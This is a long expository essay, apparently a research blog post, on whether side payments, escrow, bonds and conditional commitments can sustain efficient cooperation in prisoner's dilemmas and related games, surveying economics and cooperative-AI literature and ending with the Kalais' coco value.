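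For mutual cooperation to survive in the standard game, each player would need 3, or 6 in total, but mutual cooperation gives them only 4 between them. So no pair of promises supports (C,C). No pair supports any other outcome either, since at least one player would always want to change its promise. The players might randomize over promises, and then Alice couldn't cancel Bob's offer because she wouldn't know what it was. But Jackson and Wilkie still list voluntary contributions to a public good among the cases where side payments fail to secure efficiency, along with Cournot games, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Side payments can secure efficiency in some versions of the tragedy of the commons and of price competition.

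In other symmetric prisoner's dilemmas, the test for mutual cooperation is whether R + P is at least T + S. Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and, as before, T is a lone defector's payoff, S a lone cooperator's, and P the payoff for mutual defection. Alice can get T − (P − S) by paying Bob P − S to cooperate while she defects. Bob can do the same to her, so the 2R they get from mutual cooperation must be at least twice that amount. R must therefore be at least T + S − P, which rearranges to the test above.

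This means that the second player's cooperation must add at least as much to the total as the first player's. In the standard game, the first contribution raises the total from 0 to 3, and the second raises it only from 3 to 4. This condition fails because the public good has diminishing returns, so a player can get most of the gain by paying the other to contribute and not contributing herself.

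*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each −1. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −2 and the defector gets 1. Each player who cooperates adds 1 to the total payoff. The game just passes the test, since R + P and T + S both equal −1. If each player promises the other 1 for cooperating, (C,C) becomes an equilibrium.

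In this game, the promises are also best responses to each other. Once Bob has promised 1, he can defect and get at least 0 if Alice cooperates or at least −1 if she defects, whatever she promises him. The pair's total payoff can't exceed 0 in the first case or −1 in the second, so Alice can't get more than 0 in either. She already gets 0 from mutual cooperation, so she can't gain by changing her promise. If we looked only at this example, mutual promises would seem to be a general solution to the prisoner's dilemma.

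Promises can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players already had. Geffner and colleagues show this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve:

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers' total payoff is largest, at 3, when the first swerves and the second goes straight, and this outcome is an equilibrium. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if it occurs, which makes going straight dominant for her. The second driver then has to swerve, and the first gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything. The second driver can secure 2 with a similar promise. Their solo payoffs therefore add up to at least 4, which is more than the total in any outcome.

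The problem is less severe with more players. Yamada's *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (2003) summarizes Jackson and Wilkie's finding that with three or more players, every efficient combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome. One difference is that a single player can no longer cancel every offer. Alice can hand back what Bob has promised her, but she can't cancel his promise to Carol.

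### Does this refute Coase?

Jackson and Wilkie present their result as a qualification to the Coase theorem, which concerns costless bargaining. Economists usually explain failures of the theorem by private information, the cost of writing contracts or poor enforcement. Alice and Bob face none of these problems, but they still fail because each uses contracts to steer the other's behaviour to their own advantage. Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 article in the *Review of Economic Studies* reaches the same general conclusion as the 2002 draft.

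But Coase never said exactly what kind of agreement he had in mind, and Alice and Bob don't reach an agreement in this model. Each writes a contract alone and learns what the other has written too late to change anything. The joint contract described earlier, which takes effect only if both sign, would give them 2 each. So I think the result counts against unilateral promises rather than against bargaining in general.

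Jackson and Wilkie don't think their result refutes efficiency. Where free contracting fails, they expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on allowed contracts, bonding agents and binding adjudication.

### Paying only for the other player's action

Alice's trick relies on a promise about her own contribution. Guttman, Danziger and Schnytzer, and Varian had earlier studied matching schemes, like those of public radio donors, that don't allow such promises. In Varian's compensation mechanism, each player first names a price it will pay for the other's action, and then both act. Qin later studied such prices in the prisoner's dilemma. These researchers found that such schemes can produce efficient outcomes. Jackson and Wilkie reply that this result depends on ruling out promises about one's own actions, and that the players would strictly prefer richer contracts if they could write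 them.

The restriction matters a lot in the standard game. Suppose each player can promise only a single amount for the other's cooperation, and owes it whether or not they cooperate themselves. If Bob promises Alice 2.1, C is strictly dominant for her. She can't undo this, because her promises can't depend on her own action. Bob can then defect, collect 4 and pay 2.1, which leaves him with 1.9. By lowering his promise towards 2, he can secure nearly 2 whatever she promises, and she can do the same.

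In any equilibrium, each player must therefore get at least 2. Their payoffs add up to at most 4, so both must cooperate and get exactly 2. Mutual promises of 2 support this outcome if the players avoid weakly dominated actions. If Alice promised less than 2, she would still cooperate, but Bob would defect and she would get 1.

The same argument works in any symmetric dilemma where mutual cooperation is efficient and T + S is at least R + P. Unrestricted promises, by contrast, can support mutual cooperation only if R + P is at least T + S. In the first example from Geffner and colleagues, the two sums are equal, so both conditions hold.

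Someone has to enforce the restriction. A court might refuse to enforce Alice's payment for her own contribution, just as it might refuse to enforce a bond, but she could probably get round either refusal in the same way.

A limit on what players can afford may also be enough. Jackson and Wilkie let players promise any amount, while Yamada considers a budget constraint under which nobody can promise more at an outcome than they would earn there. Alice earns −1 when she cooperates alone, so she can't promise Bob anything at that outcome. If he has promised her 2 for cooperating, (C,D) gives her 1 and him 2. (C,D) also remains an equilibrium after any promise she can afford, because Bob can't gain by switching to cooperation. The most she can give him at (C,C) is the 2 she earns there, which leaves him with 2 after he pays her. If the players would respond to an unexpected promise by playing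 (C,D), Alice does better to stick to the mutual promise of 2.

### Taking turns

Jackson and Wilkie describe their analysis as fairly robust to the timing of promises, but timing does make some difference. Yamada (2005), in *Alternate contracts for side payments*, studies which efficient equilibria of a two-player game survive when the players take turns making binding offers. More of these equilibria survive than when the players make their offers simultaneously.

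The standard game has no efficient equilibrium to preserve, but taking turns can help there too. Suppose Alice makes her promise first and Bob responds with his. He can still cancel her offer and secure nearly 3, so she can't hope for more than 1. She can get 1 by promising him 1 if both cooperate and 3 if she defects while he cooperates. He responds by promising her 1 if he defects while she cooperates:

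| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 1, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Alice plays D | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

(C,C) is now an equilibrium, though it relies on both players choosing C when indifferent. Bob has no better response to her promise. By defecting, she gets at least 1 if he cooperates and at least 0 if he defects. The total payoff is at most 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so he can't get more than 3 in either. The players reach the efficient outcome, but the one who promises last gets three quarters of the total payoff.

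The order of promises also matters when one player has information that the other needs. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies a sender who learns the state of the world and a receiver who chooses an action after hearing the sender's message. The players commit to payments before the sender learns the state. For example, a shopkeeper might promise a refund if a product turns out to be defective, or a customer might promise a technician a tip if a repair succeeds.

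One of Geffner's examples has two equally likely states and two actions. The players always disagree about which action is better, and their preferences reverse between the states. The sender gets 3 from her preferred action, the receiver gets 2 from his, and each gets 0 from the other action. Always taking the sender's preferred action is efficient and gives a total payoff of 3, while taking the same action in both states gives 2.5 on average. If the players commit simultaneously, or if the sender commits first, no equilibrium does better than 2.5.

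If the receiver commits first, every finite game of this kind has an efficient equilibrium, but there may also be equilibria that are worse than anything the players faced without payments. If the sender commits first, an efficient equilibrium is not guaranteed, but even the worst equilibrium achieves as much as the best constant action.

### The right to refuse

Alice's one-sided offer works only if Bob accepts the money. Yamada (2003) therefore lets players refuse payments and tests this rule on the standard game. When announcing its promises, each player also commits to which payments it will accept.

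If these statements by Alice and Bob can't depend on what the other offers, the right to refuse payments doesn't help. Suppose some set of announcements supports (C,C) and leaves Alice with no more than 2. She would gain by defecting against Bob unless she owed him something for it, so he must be accepting her payments at (D,C). She can therefore promise him 1.5 at that outcome and nothing elsewhere, and refuse everything he offers her. D becomes dominant for her, Bob cooperates because he gains 0.5 by doing so, and she gets 2.5. Refusing his payments cancels his offer without requiring her to have the funds to pay them back.

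Yamada gets a different result when a player's acceptance can depend on the other's offer. To support (C,C), which gives each player 2, both promise to pay 2 if they defect while the other cooperates, and both accept payments only if the other has made exactly this promise. The resulting game has the same payoffs as the one with mutual promises of 2 for cooperation, so (C,C) is an equilibrium. If Alice instead offers Bob 1.1 to cooperate while she defects, he refuses the money, so she can't buy his cooperation.

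Bob would then prefer to take the 1.1, which would leave him with 0.1 instead of 0. His refusal deters Alice only because he has bound himself to it in advance. Yamada also proves that such contracts can support efficient outcomes with any number of players. They still work under a budget constraint if the base game's equilibria don't leave anyone with a negative payoff.

### Small pledges over several rounds

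Geffner and colleagues have the players make their promises gradually. In each round, every player can make binding pledges for each outcome, up to a fixed cap. A player can pledge to pay the other or to destroy some of its own payoff. Everyone then sees the pledges and votes on whether to have another round. If anyone votes no, the pledging ends and they play the game with the pledges made so far.

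They illustrate the protocol with this game:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| First plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, both players choose A and get 0. If both chose B, they would have 7 to share, and they could reach that outcome if the first player paid the second enough. But with a single round of promises and no cap on payments, the first player could promise the second 2.1 if only the second plays B and 1.1 if both do. B would then be dominant for the second player, and the first player would get 8.9 while the second got −1.9, which is worse for the second than the 0 they would get if nobody could make promises.

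Geffner and colleagues first consider letting either player void all the promises after seeing them. The first player could then promise to pay 6 at (B,B), which would leave payoffs of 4 and 3, and the second player would void any less generous promise. But they consider this power unrealistic because it lets players nullify each other's binding contracts.

Under a cap of 1, the first player can reach the same result by pledging 1 at (B,B) in each of six rounds. She would like to stop after the first pledge, when (B,B) is already an equilibrium and gives her 9 and the second player −2. But if she does, both players choose A and she gets 0. The cap keeps this threat credible because each player loses 2 by playing B against A, and neither can offset that loss with a pledge of 1 before the other ends the pledging.

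The protocol also works in the standard game. Suppose the cap is 0.5, and in each round both players pledge to destroy 0.5 of their own payoff if they defect while the other cooperates. After four rounds, defecting against a cooperator gives 4 − 2 = 2, the same as cooperating, so (C,C) is an equilibrium. Until then, the players can fall back on mutual defection. If Alice tries to pay Bob to cooperate while she defects, she can offer him only 0.5 before he stops the process, but he needs 1 to cooperate.

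No money passes between the players here. Each has built up a fine for its own defection, which amounts to a direct commitment made in instalments. Destroying the money works better than handing it over. If Alice owed the fine to Bob, he would get −1 + 2 = 1 by cooperating with a defector, so the players could no longer fall back on mutual defection. Geffner and colleagues prove more generally that players who can only destroy payoff can reach any outcome that is better for all of them than the original equilibrium. Players need transfers only when the efficient outcome would leave somebody worse off, as (B,B) does.

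With transfers, a small enough cap lets the players reach any division of the largest total that gives everyone strictly more than they had in the original equilibrium. The equilibrium must also be non-degenerate, which roughly means that small changes to the payoffs can't destroy it. The following game violates this condition:

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
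| First plays A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| First plays B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| First plays C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

(A,A) is an equilibrium in which each player is indifferent between A and B. The first player can break the tie in one round by pledging to destroy a little of her payoff at (A,A) and to pay the second player a little at (A,B). B then becomes dominant for at least one of them, whatever the second player pledged in the same round. The first player then stops the pledging, they both play B, and she gets 9. She would never get that much from (C,C), so the players can't reach the efficient total of 12.

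The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players will use the protocol well. In the standard game, they could stop after the first round and defect. Geffner and colleagues expect rational players to avoid such outcomes when their interests align, and suggest agreeing on a default division, such as equal shares. They mention evidential decision theory as one possible reason for optimism, because a player who expects the other to reason similarly would choose the efficient plan. But players who reason that way might cooperate in the standard game without pledging anything.

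### Rewarding players for following a plan

In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) restrict promises in a way that resembles the compensation mechanism. A plan assigns each player a strategy, and each promised payment depends only on whether its recipient follows the plan. The payments must be large enough to keep every recipient from deviating. Nobody may pay more than they could lose if the recipients deviated in the worst possible way.

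In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating, which equals what the other could gain by defecting and is less than the 0.6 the payer would lose if the other defected. With unrestricted promises, this game fails the test above, because R + P is 0.8 and T + S is 1. But here the mutual promises can survive, because each player can pay only for the other's action.

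This doesn't work in every game. The two conditions ensure that a player can't gain by only withdrawing payments or only changing its action, but it might still gain by doing both. Alice did both against the mutual promise of 2, changing her promise and then defecting. Liu and colleagues give a two-player game in which no payment plan of their kind supports the unique efficient outcome as an equilibrium of the full two-stage game. They therefore prove a weaker result, which treats a player's promise and its later action as the choices of two separate people who share the same payoffs but can't coordinate a change of plan.

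The stronger result relies on a mediator who offers each player a package of payments and a prescribed strategy. Players must accept or decline the whole package, so nobody can accept the payments and then do something else. In any finite game, this can support every outcome whose total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium. But the mediator now binds the players' actions directly, and the payments mainly give everyone a reason to accept.

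### Compared with commitments to actions

In any finite two-player game, the conditional devices of Kalai and colleagues can support an efficient outcome, along with many other outcomes. Allowing unrestricted payments may leave the players with no efficient equilibrium, even if they had one without them.

Jackson and Wilkie contrast their result with earlier work by Kalai and Samet, whose players vote in rounds on a binding agreement that needs everyone's consent. Given enough rounds, those players reach an efficient agreement. The agreement can specify how they will play a later game, so they are in effect committing to actions. Jackson and Wilkie's players commit only to payments, and their later actions must be in their interest at the time.

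This suggests that binding actions is simply more powerful than binding payments, but I don't think that is the whole explanation.

The players in the standard game also fail to cooperate if each can only rule out actions, because Alice gains by keeping D once Bob has given it up. In both cases, one player's commitment stays the same when the other's changes. Bob's promise of 2 remains in force after Alice replaces hers with something less friendly, so she can treat it as fixed when choosing her own. If Bob had a flexible lawyer, that lawyer would stop cooperating as soon as Alice dismissed hers. Yamada's conditional refusals and the right to stop after any round of pledges make payments responsive in the same way, so mutual cooperation becomes possible again.

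With responsive commitments, the players still have to agree on how to divide the gains. With staged pledges, each player can hold out for a payoff of nearly 4, much as it could hold out for its favourite lottery with the devices of Kalai and colleagues. The compensation mechanism avoids this dispute in the standard game, since every equilibrium gives each player 2, but it does so by forbidding the contracts that each player would most like to write.

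## What an outside enforcer has to see and control

The models so far assume that promises bind, but in practice someone or something has to enforce them. badger conceded that outside devices such as escrow rely on cash. If enforcers handle cash better than they handle actions, a promise to pay has an advantage that doesn't depend on how Alice reasons.

### An escrowed payment, step by step

Take Alice's one-sided promise to pay Bob 1.1 if he cooperates. An escrow holder can enforce it like this:

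1. Alice gives the holder 1.1 with instructions, and Bob confirms that the money is there.
2. Alice and Bob each choose C or D.
3. The holder finds out what Bob did.
4. If Bob cooperated, the holder sends him the 1.1. If he defected, the holder returns it to Alice.

Without the holder, the promise failed at the last step, because Alice still had the money and no reason to pay Bob. With the holder, her only decision about the money comes in step 1, before Bob has acted. Even a CDT agent will make the deposit, because it causes Bob to cooperate.

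The holder must control 1.1 and have a record of one past action. It doesn't need to know what Alice did or be able to make anyone do anything. If both players promise fees of 2, the holder must control 4 in total and have a record of both actions.

The record doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the holder reads each action correctly with probability *r*, and Alice offers a fee *f*. Bob expects her to defect, so on average he gets −1 + *rf* from cooperating and (1 − *r*)*f* from defecting. He cooperates if *f* is at least 1/(2*r* − 1). When both players promise fees, by the same reasoning each must offer at least 2/(2*r* − 1).

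| Accuracy of the record | Smallest one-sided fee | Alice's average payoff from the one-sided fee | Smallest fee when both promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 2.875 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Alice gains from the one-sided fee if the record is right more than 4/7 of the time (about 57%), whereas the matching rule needed 5/7. When both players promise fees and both cooperate, errors cost them nothing on average, because each is equally likely to miss out on a fee. But they need much larger deposits. At 60% accuracy, each has to put up 10 to protect an outcome worth 2.

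### What it takes to bind an action

One way to enforce a direct commitment is to control the action itself. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) models this with smart contracts, programs that run on a ledger shared by many computers. A player's contract acts for them for the rest of the game, and only the actions it has ruled out matter to the other players. In one example, the first player's contract will choose an infinitely bad outcome for both players unless the second player picks an outcome worth 1 to the first and −1 to the second.

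That works if the program can carry out or block the actions, as it can with transfers of digital money but not with staying silent in a police station.

The other way is to leave the action to the player but make the player's decision rule readable and unalterable, as in program equilibrium. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) described this degree of transparency as out of reach for the systems of the time. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code they are running, now offer part of it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses these environments and cites a slowdown of at most 7% on one generation of Nvidia chips. But attackers have extracted secrets from them by measuring timing and memory use. Proof of which code is running is also less useful if nobody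 can fully inspect the code or if its owner can change it afterwards.

Cryptographic proof avoids the need to trust the hardware, but it is slow. According to Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, it takes 10 to 20 times the normal running time for a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They found that most real systems instead monitored behaviour and penalized violations.

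Disclosure can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country may refuse. Their solution is a device that reveals the information only to a player whose own device is committed to the agreed plan. Under escrow, Bob also has to learn before play that Alice has made the deposit, but he doesn't have to learn how she makes decisions. The holder checks Bob's action only once it is too late for anyone to exploit knowing it.

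The contrast disappears when the action is itself a payment, as in the public-good story behind the standard game, where cooperating means paying 5 for a unit of the good. Alice and Bob could each put 5 into a smart contract that buys two units if both have paid and otherwise refunds the money. Each has then committed to cooperate if and only if the other does, and nobody has to report what either player did, because the contract holds the contributions. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) singles out investment problems as especially suited to this kind of commitment for the same reason. The only disadvantage compared with mutual fees is that each player has to deposit 5 instead of 2.

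### Bonds and hostages

When the action isn't a payment, escrow can still support a commitment to cooperate if Alice posts a bond that she forfeits by defecting. The holder's job is nearly the same as before. *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* (Qin, 2005) compares the two uses of money: players offer either to pay a penalty if they defect while the other player cooperates, or to pay a reward for the other player's cooperation. Qin notes that a neutral third party could hold either sum in escrow, and that such bonds are standard in construction and real estate.

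Qin's conditions show which penalties can lead self-interested players to cooperate. In the standard game, each penalty has to be exactly 2. A smaller one wouldn't deter defection. If Alice's penalty were 2.5, Bob could offer a penalty of only 1.5, which would make C strictly dominant for her. He would then defect, pay her 1.5 and keep 2.5.

The penalty also has to depend on what the other player did. If Alice owes 2 whenever she defects, even when Bob defects too, Bob can defect without offering a penalty of his own and get 4. So a holder who watches only Alice can enforce her bond, but such bonds won't get both players to cooperate when they choose the amounts themselves.

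Under Qin's scheme, Alice owes the penalty only if Bob has cooperated. This condition may also help in court, because it makes the arrangement look much more like an exchange. Jackson and Wilkie warned that an ordinary bond could fail there for lack of consideration.

Another legal obstacle is that common-law courts refuse to enforce agreed damages that exceed the actual harm. Alice's defection costs Bob 3 when he cooperates, so a penalty of 2 is within that limit. Qin shows that penalties stay within the limit in general, since a penalty larger than the harm would make the other player prefer to be cheated.

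Oliver Williamson, whose 1983 article Qin cites, wrote about bonds as hostages, meaning valuables that a party hands over and loses if it breaks its word. Alice's fee has to be worth something to Bob because it is meant to change his behaviour. Her bond is meant to change her own behaviour, so only she has to value it, and it could be a family heirloom or an embarrassing letter instead of money. This means badger's remark about cash is right about fees but too broad as a claim about external commitment devices.

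Another advantage of a hostage that only Alice values is that the holder has no reason to steal it. Alice also loses little when the hostage works, because she gets her heirloom back whenever she cooperates. Schelling observed that someone who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails. A one-sided fee costs Alice at least 1 every time Bob cooperates.

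### Where escrow fails

An enforcer can act only on what it can observe. Dubey and Sahi (2024), in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, use this as an argument for payments. Their example is a group of firms whose investments are private but whose output is public. A court can't enforce an agreement about how much each firm invests, but it can enforce payments that depend on output.

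The holder may not be able to tell from a bad outcome who caused it. Suppose it can see how many units of the public good exist, but not who paid for them. Alice's one-sided fee still works. She promises Bob 1.1 if there is at least one unit, and since she has no reason to buy one herself, any unit must have come from him. Mutual cooperation is harder to enforce because if there is only one unit, either player could be the defector, and any payment that punishes Alice rewards Bob.

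The holder could get around this by taking a deposit of 2 from each player and keeping both if there is exactly one unit. A lone defector would then end up with 4 − 2 = 2, no more than from cooperating. But the holder would then profit from falsely reporting that there is exactly one unit.

Dubey and Sahi also distrust promised payments that are never made in equilibrium, and count only the ones that are. Under that rule, payments can't support (C,C) in the standard game. Each player could get 4 by defecting, so each would need 4 at (C,C), where there is only 4 in total. A payment of 1 at (D,C) counts because Bob actually receives it. Escrow partly addresses their distrust, since Bob can check that the money is there even if the holder never has to pay it out.

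The holder may also be dishonest. Sun and colleagues note that a mediator can take bribes to misreport when no single participant can prove the cheating. If Alice has defected and stands to lose a penalty of 2, she would pay up to 2 for a false report, and Bob would pay up to 2 for a true one. Larger deposits compensate for an inaccurate record, as the table above shows, but they also increase the incentive to corrupt it, since at 60% accuracy a single report decides who gets 10.

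A smart contract removes the risk that whoever holds the money will keep it, but it still depends on someone to report what happened, such as the state of a river the parties agreed to clean. The people who run the ledger can also cheat. Sun and colleagues describe how those who decide the order of transactions read other people's commitments before they take effect and insert their own just before or after them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), artificial agents write contracts whose terms take effect automatically at the end of a game, but every type of contract in the study relies on an AI model as a judge.

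Even an honest enforcer can be expensive. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies outsiders who earn fees by offering players binding contracts. If Alice and Bob each get 0 without an enforcer and 2 with one, a monopolist could charge each of them almost 2.

Escrow also requires wealth, so a player with no money can cooperate but can't post a bond. A deposit big enough to outweigh the usual temptation to cheat may also be too small for a rare, much larger one. Sun and colleagues make this point about systems that rely on monitoring and penalties, and mention a case where someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

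These problems get worse when the stakes are enormous and the promise has no end date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could use escrow to credibly promise restraint towards an adversary. In the standard game, the holder returns the deposit when the game ends. But if the United States got its deposit back on a fixed schedule, it could wait for the last instalment and then attack. To avoid this problem, it could leave the resources in escrow indefinitely, provided it could still use them for legitimate purposes.

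It is also unclear how large such a deposit should be, and a country with powerful AI might be able to steal it back. The paper's proposed safeguard against theft is that whoever controls the escrow could destroy the resources if they noticed an attack. The attacker would then have to overcome the adversary and the escrow at the same time.

### When Bob can't be sure of the commitment

Schelling (1960) named two conditions for a commitment to be useful. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, summarize them: the commitment must be irreversible, and it must be reliably communicated to the other player. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even slight noise in what the second player observes eliminates the benefit of committing first.

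For example, suppose Alice can secretly choose whether to deposit the 1.1, and Bob gets a report that is right 99% of the time. If Bob were certain that she had made the deposit, he would dismiss a report of "no deposit" as an error and cooperate anyway. Alice would then do better to keep her money. So there is no equilibrium in which she always makes the deposit and he always cooperates. If neither randomizes, the only equilibrium is no deposit and mutual defection. The same argument applies to the matching rule, because if Bob were certain that Alice had bound herself to it, she would do better to stay free and defect.

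Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring randomized strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium in randomized strategies with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. The game with Alice's deposit also has such an equilibrium, in which she makes the deposit about 99.9% of the time. Bob always cooperates after a report that she has made it, and cooperates about 72% of the time after a report that she hasn't. Her average payoff is 2.89, compared with 2.9 if Bob could see the deposit perfectly.

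*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends that result to games with many players, as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* finds that the result fails in a class of games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that others choose from a continuous range. This suggests that a commitment may be more fragile when the other player responds with an amount of money than when they can only choose C or D.

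A small cost of checking can undermine a commitment as much as noise can. If Bob expects Alice to make the deposit, he won't pay to check, and if he won't check, she has no reason to make it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games such a cost leads to the same payoffs as if nobody could see the commitment, although the value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational. But in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second player choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

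Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim on students in Berlin. In each of three treatments, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. A leader who committed to an aggressive choice got 4.80 if the follower gave way, compared with 3.20 in the equilibrium without commitment. Followers saw the leader's choice without error in one treatment, with a 1% error rate in another and with a 10% error rate in the third.

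In the first round, 15, 13 and 7 leaders respectively chose to commit, so heavy noise did seem to discourage them. By the last round the numbers were 14, 19 and 14. Experienced players therefore behaved much more as van Damme and Hurkens would predict than as Bagwell would. (Huck and Müller suspect that some of the leaders with perfect observation were simply bored.)

Noise threatens both kinds of commitment in theory, but a deposit is probably easier to show clearly in practice than a decision rule, since Bob only has to check a balance and a short list of conditions. A public ledger also makes some commitments to actions easy to check. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) notes that on most blockchains anyone can read a smart contract, and that its creator loses control of it once it is running. A contract that requires a particular contract from the other player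 doesn't need to predict what other programs would do, because it can check for an exact copy.

### When both players want to cancel

Schelling's other condition was irreversibility. Escrow stops Alice from taking her money back on her own, but the holder might well return it if both players asked.

Alice and Bob have no reason to agree to cancel a payment when it is due. If Alice owes Bob 1.1 and the debt is cancelled, she gains 1.1 and he loses 1.1, so she can't offer him anything that would make them both better off.

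Punishments that hurt both players are different, because both players can want to call them off. Suppose Alice and Bob play the standard game repeatedly and have agreed to defect forever if either of them ever defects. After a defection, each would get 0 per round under the agreement but could get 2 by starting again, so both want to forget the agreement. If they can foresee this, the threat doesn't deter either of them.

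*Renegotiation in repeated games* discusses a demanding test for such agreements, which requires that the players never want to replace the rest of their agreement with another credible one that is better for both. In games without side payments, agreements that pass this test may be inefficient. If Alice is to be punished, having her cooperate for a round while Bob defects is one way to make the punishment more robust. It acts as a fine that goes to Bob, who gets 4 from the round and so wouldn't want to cancel it.

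The matching rule has the same weakness in a single round if there is time to talk. Suppose Bob has defected and the rule requires Alice to defect too, which gives them 0 each. If she could cooperate instead, they would have 3 between them, and Bob could pay her enough to make up for her loss. An equal split would give him 1.5, less than the 2 he would have had from cooperating, so the rule would still deter him. It would no longer deter him if he could bargain for more than 2 of the 3. Programs that choose at the same time avoid this problem because they leave no time to bargain between the two moves.

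Hostages that only Alice values are vulnerable too. If she defects and forfeits an heirloom that is worthless to Bob, he can sell it back to her and both gain. The same problem arises with money that the holder is supposed to destroy, as in the staged pledges of Geffner and colleagues. Suppose Alice has defected while Bob cooperated, and the holder is due to destroy 2 units of her money. If they persuade the holder to let them split it equally, she ends up with 3 instead of 2 and he ends up with 0 instead of −1, which makes defecting the better choice for her.

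Even if the holder is stubborn, the players could arrange a side deal with somebody else. Baliga and Sjöström note in *Contracting with Third Parties* that a supplementary judge can enforce such a deal if it depends on publicly observed actions, although people who want to undermine a contract may have more trouble finding an honest judge than those who wrote it. Paying the forfeited money to Bob would remove the reason to cancel, but it would also undermine the staged pledges, because they rely on mutual defection as a fallback.

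## Games in which cooperation needs a transfer anyway

Suppose enforcement cost nothing, so that Alice and Bob could bind their actions as easily as their payments. In the standard game they would have no use for money, because mutual cooperation already gives each of them 2 instead of 0. But badger's post was about less even games, and its main example is a skewed prisoner's dilemma:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
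|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 2, 18 | 0, 12 |
| Alice plays D | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

(The two cells where only one player cooperates are a reconstruction from averages that a commenter calculated for this game.)

Mutual cooperation still has the largest total, 20, but Alice gets only 2 of it, compared with 4 from mutual defection, and D is her dominant strategy. If she cooperates, Bob gets 18 from C and only 12 from D, so he cooperates too. A binding commitment from Alice alone would therefore bring about the efficient outcome, but it would leave her 2 worse off than mutual defection. Making commitments conditional doesn't help, because she can guarantee herself 4 by defecting, so (2, 18) isn't among the outcomes that the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers.

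If Bob also pays Alice an amount *t*, she gets 2 + *t* and he gets 18 − *t*. Both get more than 4 if *t* is between 2 and 14. badger finds a payment of 8 appealing because it leaves each player with 10, as in a symmetric game. The payment is part of the agreement, and the players need it however they make the agreement binding.

Binding Alice's action does make the payment smaller. If she can't bind it and Bob promises her a fee for cooperating, he has to offer at least 10, because she could get 12 by defecting against him. If she can bind herself to cooperate, any fee above 2 makes the deal worth her while.

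*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two professional wrestlers who face the same kind of problem. The winner of their match gets $1,000, and they share a $500 bonus if they put on a choreographed show instead of really fighting. If both perform, each expects $750. If only one fights, he wins the $1,000. If one of them would win a real fight 90% of the time, he expects $900 from fighting, so he won't agree to perform unless the other pays him at least $150. The weaker wrestler, who expects only $100 from a fight, would pay up to $650.

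### The coco value

A range from 2 to 14 leaves plenty to argue about. badger's post recommends a way of choosing one point in it, the coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which comes from Adam and Ehud Kalai, who also worked on the commitment folk theorem. Their method applies to any two-player game with transferable utility. If Alice gets A and Bob gets B in some cell, the cell splits into two parts:

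(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

Doing this for every cell produces two games. In the team game, both players always get the same payoff, so they agree on which cell is best. In the advantage game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Such a game has a minmax value, the average payoff that Alice can guarantee and that Bob can stop her from exceeding. The coco value adds the two results together:

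- Alice's coco value = largest (A + B)/2 + minmax value of (A − B)/2
- Bob's coco value = largest (A + B)/2 − minmax value of (A − B)/2

The players take the actions that give the highest payoff in the team game. They use the advantage game only to calculate who pays whom.

In badger's version of the Kalais' main example, Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. The airport has 40 customers and the beach has 100. If both vendors choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Alice makes $2 per customer and Bob makes $1.

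| Alice | Bob | Payoffs | Team game | Advantage game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 40, 20 | 30, 30 | 10, −10 |
| Airport | Beach | 80, 100 | 90, 90 | −10, 10 |
| Beach | Airport | 200, 40 | 120, 120 | 80, −80 |
| Beach | Beach | 100, 50 | 75, 75 | 25, −25 |

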